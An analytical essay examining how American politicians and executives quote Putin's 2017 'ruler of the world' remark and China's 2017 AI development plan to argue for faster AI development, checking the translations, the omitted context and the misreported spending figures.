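# How quoted adversary statements are used to justify AI acceleration at home

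## What is the argument, and which statements does it rest on?

American politicians, officials and company executives often support their requests for artificial intelligence (AI) policy by quoting a foreign leader or government. The two best-known quotations date from 2017. In one, Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, said that the leader in AI would rule the world. The other comes from the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 plan), which China's cabinet, the State Council, issued that July with the goal of leading the field by 2030. People cite both as evidence for the race argument, which is that a rival state is trying to win in AI, so one's own country must fund AI more, build it faster or regulate it less. Acceleration is policy meant to speed up AI at home through public money, faster permits, government purchasing or fewer rules. It often conflicts with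 safety measures, which are rules or practices meant to reduce harm from AI, such as testing before release, incident reporting or an agreed slowdown.

In a recent example, David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, testified before the Senate Banking Committee on June 11, 2026. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) wrote that nations which master AI-guided precision warfare will hold enormous advantages. Although the testimony concerns China, he added a footnote quoting Russian President Putin: "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." The footnote gives a year but no source. Feith asked the senators to pass a package of bills on advanced chips, chipmaking machinery, remote access to computing power and the copying of American models. In summary, he wrote that the United States should "innovate aggressively at home" and deny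 China the technology it needs to overtake.

Feith mainly wanted export controls, which restrict what American companies may sell abroad. Senator Ted Budd argued more directly for acceleration at a September 2025 hearing with Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. In Rev's transcript, *Senate Commerce Hearing on AI Strategy*, Budd cites Chinese plans to become "the global leader in AI by 2030". He then asks how Congress can "remove roadblocks" for developers and calls for permitting reform so that the United States does not lose the race for lack of energy.

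### The steps of the argument

Speakers seldom spell the race argument out in full. It has five steps:

1. A rival's leader or government said X.
2. X shows that the rival has a certain aim, usually to lead the world in AI.
3. The rival can achieve that aim.
4. Its success would be disastrous for us.
5. Therefore we should spend more on AI, build it faster or regulate it less.

An accurate quotation establishes that the rival said X. It is also some evidence of an aim, but how much depends on the kind of statement. Putin's is a prediction about whoever comes to lead. It doesn't declare that Russia intends to be that leader, still less that China does. A government plan with a target date does state an aim, but officials write targets partly to move their own ministries and provinces, and a target can be more ambitious than the policy behind it. Spending is a useful check. Matt Pottinger (2026),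 in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Beijing had set aside nearly $70 billion for its chip industry in December 2025, on top of an estimated $145 billion since 2014. Sums that large show a serious purpose, regardless of what anyone said in a speech.

A rival's declaration of intent does not show that it can succeed, which depends on chips, money, engineers and models. Witnesses' evidence on this point is mixed. Feith cited an estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce about 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. Yusuf Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, put China's best models about seven months behind America's. Representative Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee, said in July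 2026 that Chinese models trailed by only a few points on leading benchmarks, and also that private investment in American AI companies was more than twenty-three times China's. These figures are compatible, but a listener could use them to describe the race as either nearly tied or lopsided.

An admission of weakness is a partial exception, because it is evidence about ability as well as aims. In April 2025 China's leader, Xi Jinping, told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, to "face up to the gap" in core AI technologies. Pottinger took this as a sign of frustration, "even desperation". In testimony to a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee, Tarun Chhabra (2025), of the AI company Anthropic, called it a rare admission of vulnerability. Such an admission is better evidence than a boast, although a leader who wants officials to work harder has reason to emphasize how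 far behind they are.

The claim that a rival's success would be disastrous rests on a judgment about what AI will make possible and what the rival would do with it. Dmitri Alperovitch (2026), who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a House committee that "the stakes could not be higher" because AI would transform every industry, battlefield and government. At Budd's hearing, Senator Ted Cruz warned of "an order built on surveillance and coercion" if China wins. Putin made a similar claim about how much the leader in AI would gain, which probably explains much of his remark's appeal. But the remark is a politician's forecast, and quoting it adds a famous name to the claim without adding evidence. At Feith's own hearing, Senator Jim Banks made the point without citing Putin, saying that the nation that leads in AI "will set the terms of the world's economy" (Lucy Quaggin,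 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*).

The widest disagreement is over what to do. On December 3, 2026, Jensen Huang (2026), chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the same Banking Committee that "America must win the global AI competition". He gave national security and prosperity as the reasons and cited no foreign statement. He then said that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology. Nvidia has called export controls "misguided", while Feith thinks they are essential to winning. Mahmood, who works at the America First Policy Institute, used China's ambitions to argue for safety measures, or something close to them: $50 million to $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that evaluates AI models, and minimum security standards at AI companies, possibly with mandatory incident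 reports.

Even if China wants to lead in AI, might succeed, and would do harm if it did, anyone arguing against a particular rule must also show that the rule slows American AI appreciably and that the lost speed matters more than the harm the rule would prevent. No remark by Putin or Xi bears on either point.

### The recurrent statements

Three sets of statements come up repeatedly. The table lists the conclusions American speakers draw from them, and speakers can use the same statement to support more than one conclusion.

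| Speaker or text | Date | Usual English wording | Usual conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Putin | 2017 | "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world" | AI decides who holds power, so the United States must stay ahead (Feith) |
| China's State Council, the 2017 plan | July 2017 | China is to be "a world leader" or "the global leader" in AI by 2030 | Remove regulatory obstacles and speed up permits (Budd, in Rev) |
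| Xi Jinping, on AI and chips as strategic technologies | April and October 2025 | "Face up to the gap"; "firmly seize the initiative in AI"; "extraordinary measures" | China is behind and knows it, so keep chips out of its reach (Pottinger) |

Each use of such a statement raises three questions: whether the wording is accurate, whether the omitted context changes the meaning, and whether the conclusion follows from the words. Feith's footnote gives the familiar English version of Putin's statement but no source, so a reader cannot trace it back to the Russian. Feith does rather well on context, because he kept the preceding sentence, in which Putin said that AI also brings "threats that are difficult to predict". A reader who sees only the line about ruling the world would not learn that Putin had mentioned dangers at all. The conclusion is the weak point, since Putin's forecast about whoever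 leads in AI gives no reason to choose export controls over any other way of leading.

The 2030 goal shows why the wording of a statement needs to be checked separately. South China Morning Post's *China willing to buy or steal US tech* describes Beijing's push to become "a world leader" in AI by that year. Budd said the goal was to become "the global leader". Mahmood wrote of ambitions "to overtake the United States by 2030", and then of a hope for world dominance by the same date, citing the American intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment. The difference matters because a field can have several world leaders but only one dominant country. Representative Shri Thanedar, a Democrat, also took the goal from an American source, a Justice Department warning that China seeks to become "the AI leader by 2030". In Rev's *Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, Thanedar uses it to attack President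 Donald Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. Speakers who rely on their own government's summary repeat any changes it made to the original.

Many versions of the race argument quote nobody and rely on an attributed intention, which is a claim about what a rival wants made without any statement by that rival. Babin told the House Science Committee that China's ruling party had made AI "a national priority" and was spending to match. Babin then gave the figures on Chinese models, accused Beijing of targeting American laboratories, and concluded, "That is exactly why this budget matters." Babin cited no Chinese speech or document, though the 2017 plan would have supported the claim about priorities.

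Other attributed intentions are harder to support, especially those about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, which would far exceed any human in nearly every field. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the argument, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the first recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was that the United States establish a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

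Published Chinese policy gives such claims little support. Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in AI Plus, China's 2025 policy for spreading AI applications through its economy and public services. Kyle Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology for many sectors and are not aiming for AGI. Governments keep some aims secret, so an attributed intention may still be true. But listeners have to trust the speaker, whereas they could look up a quotation.

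### Why 2017, and who decides

Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race with China to the State Council's 2017 plan. The plan gave American speakers an official document and a deadline to cite, and Putin's remark came within months of it. Defense circles took notice at once. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS placed the United States "at the precipice of another defining moment in history". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook applied the argument to regulation, telling senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

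Where a speaker makes the argument depends on who can grant the request. Congress controls federal money. The president sends it a budget request each year and its committees hold hearings such as Babin's, but the request is not binding until Congress appropriates the funds. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon asked to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields drones, from $225 million to $55 billion, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

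Congress also writes the laws under which federal agencies make and enforce rules, and Cruz told Kratsios that the administration "cannot do this alone". Cruz's Sandbox Act, which Budd praised, would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers or modifications of regulations they say obstruct them, if they commit in writing to limiting risks to health and consumers. A president can direct the agencies faster by executive order, but an order cannot appropriate money or exceed the president's legal powers, and a successor can cancel it. On the first day of his new term in January 2025, Trump revoked President Joe Biden's order on AI.

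States pass their own AI laws. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them, and its opponents warned that it would give China the lead. Such concerns led to interest in preemption, a federal measure that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. Supporters in Congress tried and failed to pass such a measure. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to sue states whose AI laws are "onerous" and to limit those states' access to certain federal funds, including broadband money. Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) reported that by mid-January 2026 the White House was preparing recommendations to Congress for a national standard that would override state laws, and that Kratsios gave House members few details about it.

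## What did Putin say about AI in 2017?

On September 1, 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, Putin gave a televised "open lesson" to schoolchildren from Yaroslavl. He was also due to visit a careers forum there. According to RIA News' *President of Russia* (2017), representatives of the space agency Roskosmos, the nuclear corporation Rosatom and the Kurchatov Institute, a research center, were to help talented pupils decide on their future work. RT, Russia's state-funded international broadcaster, reported in *‘Whoever leads in AI will rule the world’* that the lesson lasted 45 minutes and drew more than a million viewers, with 16,000 schools taking part.

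Putin's opening remarks were about competition and careers and did not mention AI. The website Russialist reposted them from the Kremlin's English text, Kremlin.ru's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), and its repost covers only these remarks. Putin told the pupils that some countries had far more people than Russia, or better technology and administration. He said Russia needed "qualitatively new advances" to keep its sovereignty and give its people better lives. He said he was speaking of competitors, not enemies. He mentioned space, energy, transport, biology and cognitive science as promising fields and urged the pupils to choose a profession early.

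Putin must therefore have made the AI remark at another point in the event, and its familiar English wording comes from journalists. Besides RT's translation, early versions appear in the Associated Press's *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence* (2017) and a CNN report that GantNews republished.

### The wording and the missing sentences

| Subject | RT | Associated Press | CNN, in GantNews |
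|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers | "threats that are difficult to predict" | "threats that are difficult to predict now" | "threats that are difficult to foresee today" |
| The leader in AI | "Whoever becomes the leader" in AI "will become the ruler of the world" | "the one who becomes the leader" in AI "will be the ruler of the world" | Same as RT |
| Monopoly | Putin would not like anyone to "monopolize" the field | "strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position" | Better to keep a monopoly out of any one "pair of hands" |
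| If Russia leads | It will share its know-how, "the same way we share our nuclear technologies today" | It would be ready to share its know-how with other nations | It will share, as it does "with atomic and nuclear technology" |
| Drones | No mention | The side that loses its drones will have "no other choice but to surrender" | No mention |

The translations agree on everything important. The business news outlet RBC recalled the Russian phrase for "ruler of the world" as *vlastelin mira* (властелин мира) in *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026). *Vlastelin* is a rather grand word for someone who holds power over others, and "ruler" is a fair translation, though "master" or "lord" would also work. Settling the finer points would take a Russian recording or transcript of the whole passage.

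Journalists were less precise when they paraphrased the remark. The Associated Press wrote of whoever "reaches a breakthrough", RT of whoever masters AI first, and CNN of "the country that takes the lead". Fox Business' *Russia's Putin* also referred to a leading country and added that it would be the "leader in military might". Putin didn't mention countries, armies or being first in the quoted sentence. AIwire's *Putin* (2017) noted on the day of the lesson that "leader" presumably meant a company, a country or a region such as the European Union. The additions make the remark sound more like a description of a race between states, which would end when one came first, even though leadership in a technology can pass from one leader to another.

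Some outlets went further and reported that Russia would use AI to take over the world. Meyer (2017) corrected them three days after the lesson in the *Fortune* article *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, which pointed to what Putin had said about monopoly and sharing. People who repeat the quotation usually leave those sentences out, so the remark can pass for a boast or a threat, although Putin was describing a concentration of power that he said he wanted to prevent.

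Even in full, the passage is not a plea for cooperation. Fear that someone else will monopolize AI is a good reason to compete, and a supporter of the race argument could quote the whole passage. Putin's promise to share may also have been insincere, since it applied only if Russia came to lead and required nothing of him when he made it. His nuclear comparison suggests limited sharing, because Russia sells reactors and fuel abroad but keeps its weapons designs to itself.

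Putin also predicted that drones would fight future wars and that a country would have to surrender once the other side had destroyed its drones. This suggests that he associated advanced technology and power at least partly with war. The Associated Press did not specify whether he said this in the same answer as the line about ruling the world, but anyone who restores the reassuring sentences about sharing ought to restore this prediction too.

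People disagreed within days about what followed from the remark. Putin himself said that Russia would share the technology. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, tweeted in response that national competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. Neither man concluded that a government should remove rules on AI developers.

### What Putin may have meant

The setting suggests that Putin wanted to encourage the students. He was speaking to teenagers at an event about choosing a career, and telling them that a field will decide who rules the world is one way to make it attractive. RT reported that he also talked about space, medicine and the human brain, and that he thought research on using eye movements to operate machines offered unlimited opportunities. Since he was enthusiastic about other research too, he may not have weighed every word about AI.

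Others have taken the remark as a statement of Russian ambition. This reading has some basis, since Putin had just told the pupils that Russia must outdo its competitors to stay sovereign, and he spoke of what would happen "if we become leaders". The Defense Ministry had also announced in April 2017 that it would supply the army with AI-powered robotic units by 2025, according to EWDN's *Putin to Russian students*. At the time, Russia's military robots and drones still needed remote operators. CNN, citing state media, described work on cruise missiles that could analyze radar signals and choose their own altitude, speed and direction. But Putin did not announce a target, a budget or a program for AI in any of the three news reports.

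Read literally, the sentence is a general prediction. *Putin and Musk are right* (2017), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, treated it this way. It said that no head of state had put the point so frankly, but that national security leaders in the United States, China and elsewhere increasingly agreed with it. A London School of Economics blog post reads the sentence more gently, as drawing attention to AI's benefits and to the new business and social leaders it would create. That reading is hard to reconcile with Putin's warning about monopoly, and even harder to reconcile with his remarks about drones.

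Putin's words are best read as a general prediction, and his wish to encourage students explains why he made it when speaking to them. It is reasonable to guess that he also wanted Russia to be strong in AI, but the 2017 sentence is poor evidence for that. His later speeches and decrees are much better evidence.

### What Russia said and did afterward

On October 10, 2019, Putin signed a decree approving a national AI strategy that runs to 2030. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019). The decree required the government to report to Putin on progress every year and to provide money in the budgets for 2020 through 2030. One goal is for Russia to hold "leading positions the world over" in AI. The strategy describes the aim more specifically as "entry into the group of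 world leaders", and elsewhere expresses hope for "a significant share of the global market". These are the aims of a country that wants to catch up, and several countries could achieve them at once.

The strategy also covers the same subjects as the neglected parts of the 2017 remark. The government complained that a few leading participants in the world market were working "to ensure their dominance" and to keep competitors out. It made technological sovereignty, meaning reliance mainly on domestic AI, a basic principle. It also acknowledged that developing "strong" AI, which could think and adapt like a person, might have negative as well as positive consequences. Putin had promised the pupils that Russia would share its know-how, while the strategy calls for supporting exports of Russian AI products.

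Putin has since repeated his warning about someone else monopolizing AI more insistently than his remark about ruling the world. In November 2023, at AI Journey, an annual conference in Moscow, he called the monopolistic dominance of foreign AI in Russia "unacceptable, dangerous and inadmissible", the Associated Press reported. His complaint was partly cultural. He said models trained on Western data could leave out Russian literature, music and science as if they did not exist. He promised more money for supercomputers and for research on large language models.

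In the same speech, Putin made a version of the race argument himself, saying that bans on developing a technology could not work because others would carry on with it and Russia would "only fall behind". American opponents of AI rules make much the same case about China. Putin also said that safeguards were necessary, and predicted that countries would want an agreement as soon as they felt the threat of uncontrolled AI.

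Putin put more emphasis on dependence over the next two years. In November 2024 he told the Valdai Discussion Club, a forum on international affairs, that AI platforms were mostly of foreign origin and that Russia needed its own "sovereign" AI, according to HSE, a Moscow university. *Putin calls for Russia to become AI leader* (2024), a news report on his remarks that month, says he compared AI to nuclear fission. Meduza's *Russian authorities rush out new ‘patriotic’ lesson for high schoolers* (2024) describes how the Education Ministry then rushed his statements into a patriotic lesson for grades 8 to 11. In November 2025 he told an AI conference that "we cannot allow critical dependence on foreign systems". He called this a question of "state, technological, and, one could say, value sovereignty", as translated in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear energy can power Russia’s AI, says Putin*.

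He has also kept warning about AI's dangers. At the 2020 AI Journey conference he said that AI carried risks and that, as with nuclear energy, much depended on how carefully people used it, including for military purposes (consult-cct.ru, *Человек должен контролировать машины*, in Russian). On October 1, 2026, again at Valdai, he warned that "digital totalitarianism" would be as grim and inhumane as the totalitarian societies of the past. He said that nobody could stop technical progress, but that people had to recognize its consequences, especially in military use (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, *Путин предупредил об опасности цифрового тоталитаризма*, 2026). These warnings show that his mention of dangers in 2017 was more than a passing phrase, though they do not show that his government is cautious in practice.

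Putin returned to the famous line at the latest AI Journey conference, on November 26, 2026, and Russian outlets gave different accounts of what he said. RBC reported that he had revised it and now thought that even the newest models did not guarantee superiority, which would also require people and autonomous systems to work together. Infox.ru's *Страна-лидер в ИИ станет властелином миро* (2026) reported that he had repeated it, warning that the countries leading in AI would become rulers of the world and adding, "I spoke about this 10 years ago". Both reports could be accurate if Putin first recalled the line and then qualified it.

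Even Russian outlets have begun to report the 2017 remark differently. RBC recalled it as a claim that a monopoly in AI would make its holder ruler of the world. In the 2017 translations, the leader in AI becomes the ruler, and Putin mentions monopoly separately, as something to avoid. Infox's version had several countries ruling the world together. An American who now quotes Putin on AI should say which year's statement they mean.

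### Russia's position in AI

Russia is not among the leading AI powers. After the 2023 speech, GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"* cited a count by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI of significant machine learning systems. The United States had 16, the United Kingdom eight, China three and Russia one. The count is old, and it is a poor guide to military uses of AI, which a government may keep secret. GZERO attributed some of Russia's weakness to the Kremlin, which it said had interfered with Yandex, Russia's main search company, and relied on state-owned firms such as the bank Sberbank, with limited results.

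Both companies have current products. At the 2025 AI Journey conference, Putin saw assistants built on Sber's GigaChat model, as well as Yandex's Alice AI, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions*. He also said that nuclear power would let Russia keep adding computing capacity for AI. The products he saw show that Russia can build its own models, but not that those models match the best foreign ones.

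On November 19, 2026, after meeting Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, Putin said that Russia had a "global advantage" in AI, according to RT's *Путин заявил о глобальном преимуществе России в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026). But a week later, at AI Journey, he warned that Russia must not end up in a position where someone abroad could press a button and everything would stop working. The warning is more believable than the boast, since leaders have little to gain from inventing such a weakness.

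Putin's proposals at the conference also suit a country trying to reduce its dependence. Shilova's *Путин выступил на конференции «Путешествие в мир искусственного интеллекта». Главное* (2026) lists among them an update of the national strategy to 2036 and priorities for introducing domestic models. Putin also suggested public-private partnerships to build data centers quickly, according to Vedomosti's *Что сказал Путин о стратегии развития ИИ, суверенных моделях и запретах* (2026). Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026), an English report on the same speech, emphasizes spreading AI through the economy and daily life.

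### Why people quote Putin about China

Given Russia's position, Putin seems an odd person to quote in an argument about China, as Feith did in the Senate testimony. Speakers use the remark partly because "whoever" names no country, so they can apply it to any rival. It is also short and memorable, and it comes from a president whom most American politicians regard as an adversary. The timing helped too, because China had published its 2017 plan that summer.

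The press made the connection to China on its own. As the LSE post observed, journalists widely took Putin to be drawing divisions between nations, particularly the United States and China. In July 2026 TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Vladimir Putin on AI* still introduced the remark with a paragraph about superpowers, "the US and China in particular", and AI's potential for dominating the world stage.

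When Putin said in 2017 that a monopoly on AI would be undesirable, he may well have had the United States in mind. He named no one then, but by 2023 he was openly complaining about Western dominance in the field, which American companies led. If he already held that view at the lesson in Yaroslavl, he was worried about the same American leadership that American speakers now quote him to promote. This is an inference from his later speeches, and the 2017 reports can't confirm it.

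Someone who defends using the quotation can reply that a forecast may be right whoever makes it, and that the leader of a weaker country might see more clearly than most what it means to depend on someone else's technology. If Chinese officials believe the same thing, as the CNAS commentary suggested, Putin's sentence is a fair illustration of a view that matters a great deal in Beijing. But evidence that they hold this view and act on it would still have to come from China.

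## What does China's 2017 plan commit it to by 2030?

China's State Council completed the 2017 plan on July 8 and published it on July 20, six weeks before Putin's open lesson. It is a long official document on one subject, so readers can check claims about it more easily than claims about Putin's remark. *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017) provided an English version of the whole text within two weeks for DigiChina, a project on Chinese technology policy whose work Stanford University now hosts.

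The State Council began by calling AI "a new focus of international competition" and saying that the major developed countries were already using AI strategies to become more competitive and protect their security. It concluded that China had to plan nationally and "firmly seize the strategic initiative". This comes close to a race argument, although the State Council quoted no foreign leader and never named the United States. It also cited domestic reasons, including a slowing economy, an aging population, and the need for better medical care, courts and city services. The government also wanted to keep society stable, partly by detecting changes in public mood early.

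### The goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030

| Year | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Laws and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and rules in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; some technologies and applications world-leading | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws; ability to assess and control AI's safety |
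| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications at world-leading levels | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws, norms and policies |

The plan's yuan figures are targets for the size of industries. *China bets big on artificial intelligence* (2017), a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, described the 2025 target as annual output of 400 billion yuan ($59 billion). At the same exchange rate, the core industry's 2030 target is just under $150 billion. To meet the targets in order, the core industry would have to grow by about 20% a year throughout the 2020s.

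The State Council did not define the "core" industry or the "related" ones. This gives officials a lot of room to decide what to count, especially for the larger figure, since they can classify more factories and services as related to AI. It is also hard to judge whether China has already passed the 2030 target without an official count of the core industry and a statement of what that count includes. Estimates of how much companies and governments invest in AI cannot settle this, because investment is different from the industry's output.

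Americans usually quote or paraphrase the plan's 2030 goal, which is to make China "the world's primary AI innovation center". *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), the translators' own commentary, also uses "premier innovation center". The Chinese adjective, *zhuyao* (主要), can mean either "main" or "major", and Chinese has no articles, so the phrase could also be translated as "a major AI innovation center of the world". "Primary" fits better with the rest of the paragraph, which includes "occupying the commanding heights" of the technology. An innovation center is a place where people make discoveries and build companies. Becoming the main one is a high ambition, but it does not require any other country to stop doing those things, and it falls short of ruling the world.

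The State Council also admitted that China was behind. It said China lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, was weak in high-end chips, and had far too few leading researchers. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, two of the translators, thought this candor made the plan's ambition more striking, because its drafters knew how difficult the goals were.

China can fairly claim to have met its 2025 goal of making some of its technologies and applications world-leading. Ngor Luong of CSET told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China had become a leader in AI research by publications and citations and led the world in AI patents (Luong 2024). In April 2026 Chan testified that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. But he said that China's best models trailed the best American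 ones by several months or more, so China was not yet the field's primary center.

### Military use and military-civil fusion

One of the plan's six main tasks is to strengthen what the translators call "military-civilian integration" in AI. Most English writers call this policy military-civil fusion. It means that the civilian economy and the armed forces share research, technology and facilities with each other.

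Under this heading the State Council asked for regular contact among research institutes, universities, companies and the defense industry. It wanted AI to support command decisions, defense equipment and "military deduction", which probably means war-gaming. It encouraged civilian researchers to join major defense projects and wanted defense technology put to civilian use. Elsewhere it listed national defense among the fields that would use AI widely by 2025.

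Luong gave the example of 4Paradigm, a company that sells AI for civilian purposes. In 2020 the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, also awarded it a contract for software to help with decisions and to team people with machines. The state can also influence companies as a shareholder. For example, a subsidiary of a state-owned electronics group holds 36% of Hikvision, which makes surveillance equipment.

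American writers sometimes describe fusion as much more complete. Manning (2025), in *China's AI Surge*, called it a "whole-of-society" approach to modern warfare. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute wrote in the magazine *Commentary* in 2024 that under Chinese law anything private companies develop in AI "automatically belongs" to the PLA. Nothing in the 2017 plan creates such a right. Its verbs in this section are "encourage", "promote" and "guide", and the PLA would not need to buy 4Paradigm's software if it already owned it. The Chinese government has great power to pressure private companies, and few would refuse a serious request from it, but that power does not give it ownership of their work. Elsa Kania, another of the translators, also expected that moving advances from one sector to the other would often be difficult.

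The 2017 plan has an important military part as well as an economic one, but the PLA's interest in AI does not depend on it. Kania wrote that the PLA was preparing for "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI would change how armies fight. Eight years later, James Mulvenon of Pamir Consulting told a Senate subcommittee about the PLA's continuing efforts to advance beyond its "informatized" stage (Mulvenon (2025)).

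### Laws, ethics and safety

The State Council titled its first chapter on supporting measures "Develop laws, regulations, and ethical norms that promote the development of AI". It asked officials to study who should bear civil and criminal responsibility when AI causes harm, to protect privacy, and to make systems traceable so that someone is accountable for them. It also wanted a code of conduct for AI product designers, assessments of possible dangers, and emergency plans. Self-driving cars and service robots were to get safety rules first because they were closest to wide use.

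Under another chapter, regulators were to oversee both the design of algorithms and their use, test important systems, and punish companies that abused data or violated privacy. The State Council expected the main problem to be lost jobs in the near term and effects on social ethics in the long term. It also promised to work with other countries on common problems, including "robot alienation", which seems to refer to machines turning against the people they serve.

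Several of these ideas are safety measures in the ordinary sense. Triolo and Webster called the attention to law and ethics "uncommonly foresighted", but added that Chinese regulation would reflect the government's ideology. The word for safety, *anquan* (安全), also means security, and the plan also includes more video analysis, biometric identification and intelligent police equipment. As the chapter's title suggests, the State Council wanted rules partly so that companies could put new technology to use quickly. It did not propose slowing research.

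### What kind of document the plan is

*A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), a second English translation of the plan from China's State Council, includes the covering notice. In it, the State Council tells the provincial governments, its own ministries and the institutions it controls directly to "please carefully implement" the plan. China Justice Observer's database of Chinese law lists the plan as *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence (2017)* (2017) and classifies it as "Government policy" that applies nationwide and remains valid. The intended readers were therefore Chinese officials, and the plan commits them to work toward its goals without making it illegal to miss one.

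A State Council plan like this one is mainly a signal to officials. *China's New AI Plan*, a ChinaTalk newsletter article about a later State Council policy, describes the council as the body that coordinates 26 ministries and 31 provincial-level governments. Ambitious officials study its documents closely to learn what Beijing will reward, and numerical targets encourage them to start programs that show their commitment. According to the article, such campaigns have produced as many disasters as successes, the latest disaster being Zero Covid, the government's attempt to eliminate the virus.

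Other government offices filled in the plan's details later. The State Council told the Ministry of Science and Technology to set up an office to carry out the plan, and asked for yearly assessments and adjustments as technology changed. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) covers a three-year program from the industry ministry, one of several documents that added more immediate measures to parts of the plan. The government also launched a large AI research project in 2018, according to Luong.

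The plan contains no overall budget. Its chapter on resources calls for officials to make full use of existing money and facilities and to draw in private capital, with the state guiding and the market dominant. It mentions tax breaks, venture capital and joint projects between government and business but gives no sum for any of them. According to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, Beijing had not announced a funding total for its AI strategy, though the amount was clearly in the billions.

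The translators disagreed somewhat about how much weight to give the plan. Rogier Creemers compared it to a list of wishes for Santa, with little explanation of how to fulfill them, and thought that some phrases were included only to placate rival parts of the bureaucracy. Triolo and Webster thought it reflected a science ministry's effort to stay relevant as it lost influence. Kania was more impressed by the detailed research agenda and the prospect of substantial funding, and thought that China might surpass the United States. Even Creemers warned against dismissing the plan as paperwork, because drafting it had required political capital and considerable resources would follow.

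China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets, as Triolo and Goodrich (2018) pointed out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, so some of what happened after July 2017 would have happened without the plan.

### How the industry target became government spending

Some writers have misreported the 1 trillion yuan industry target as a sum that the Chinese government will spend. An early news story, quoted in Mother Jones' *Clickbait For the Day* (2017), accurately described an aim to "build a domestic industry worth almost $150 billion". But on July 21, a day after the plan's release, Mashable's *China thinks it can build better AI than Google* (Pachal, 2017) opened by saying that China was "willing to bet $150 billion", and its headline referred to "spending tons of money". The article's second paragraph correctly described a $150 billion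 industry.

The mistake had reached Congress by April 2018, when Darrell West told the Joint Economic Committee that China had "set a national goal of investing $150 billion in AI" at its 19th Party Congress (Brookings, 2018). The Party Congress met in October 2017, three months after the State Council issued the plan. West contrasted the $150 billion with his figure of $1.1 billion for American spending on unclassified AI technology to argue that the United States should increase its research funding.

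Suppose that a Chinese company sells $10 million worth of speech-recognition software in 2030. The sale adds $10 million to the size of the industry, even if the government has never given the company anything. If the government instead spends $10 million on a laboratory that produces no product, public spending rises, but the industry's sales may not change. The target also describes the industry's size in one future year, whereas "investing $150 billion" suggests a fund that the government pays out over time. One of West's two figures was government spending and the other was what an industry might be worth in 2030, so a listener who compared them would have wrongly thought that China planned to outspend the United States by more than a hundred to one.

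The error persisted in 2024, when Herman wrote in his essay that Xi had already "set aside $150 billion in government funding" to make China the first AI-driven country. His wording is further from the plan than West's because it describes a goal as money that already exists. He discussed the essay that summer in The Commentary Magazine Podcast's *China's AI Colossus* (2024).

Other Chinese programs of about this size may have added to the confusion. According to CFR, China eventually allocated $150 billion over ten years to its 2014 semiconductor plan. More recently, it created a $138 billion national venture fund whose priorities include robotics, according to Chan. Both are real commitments, but they are separate from the 2030 target and are not for AI alone.

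### What the Chinese government spends

*Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019), a CSET paper, estimates how much the Chinese government actually spent on AI research and development in 2018. It starts from the Finance Ministry's figures for all fields, which total $63.3 billion, and uses grant descriptions and calls for proposals to estimate AI's share. That share was about 1% to 3% of basic research and 3% to 10% of applied research and development, or $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion in civilian spending.

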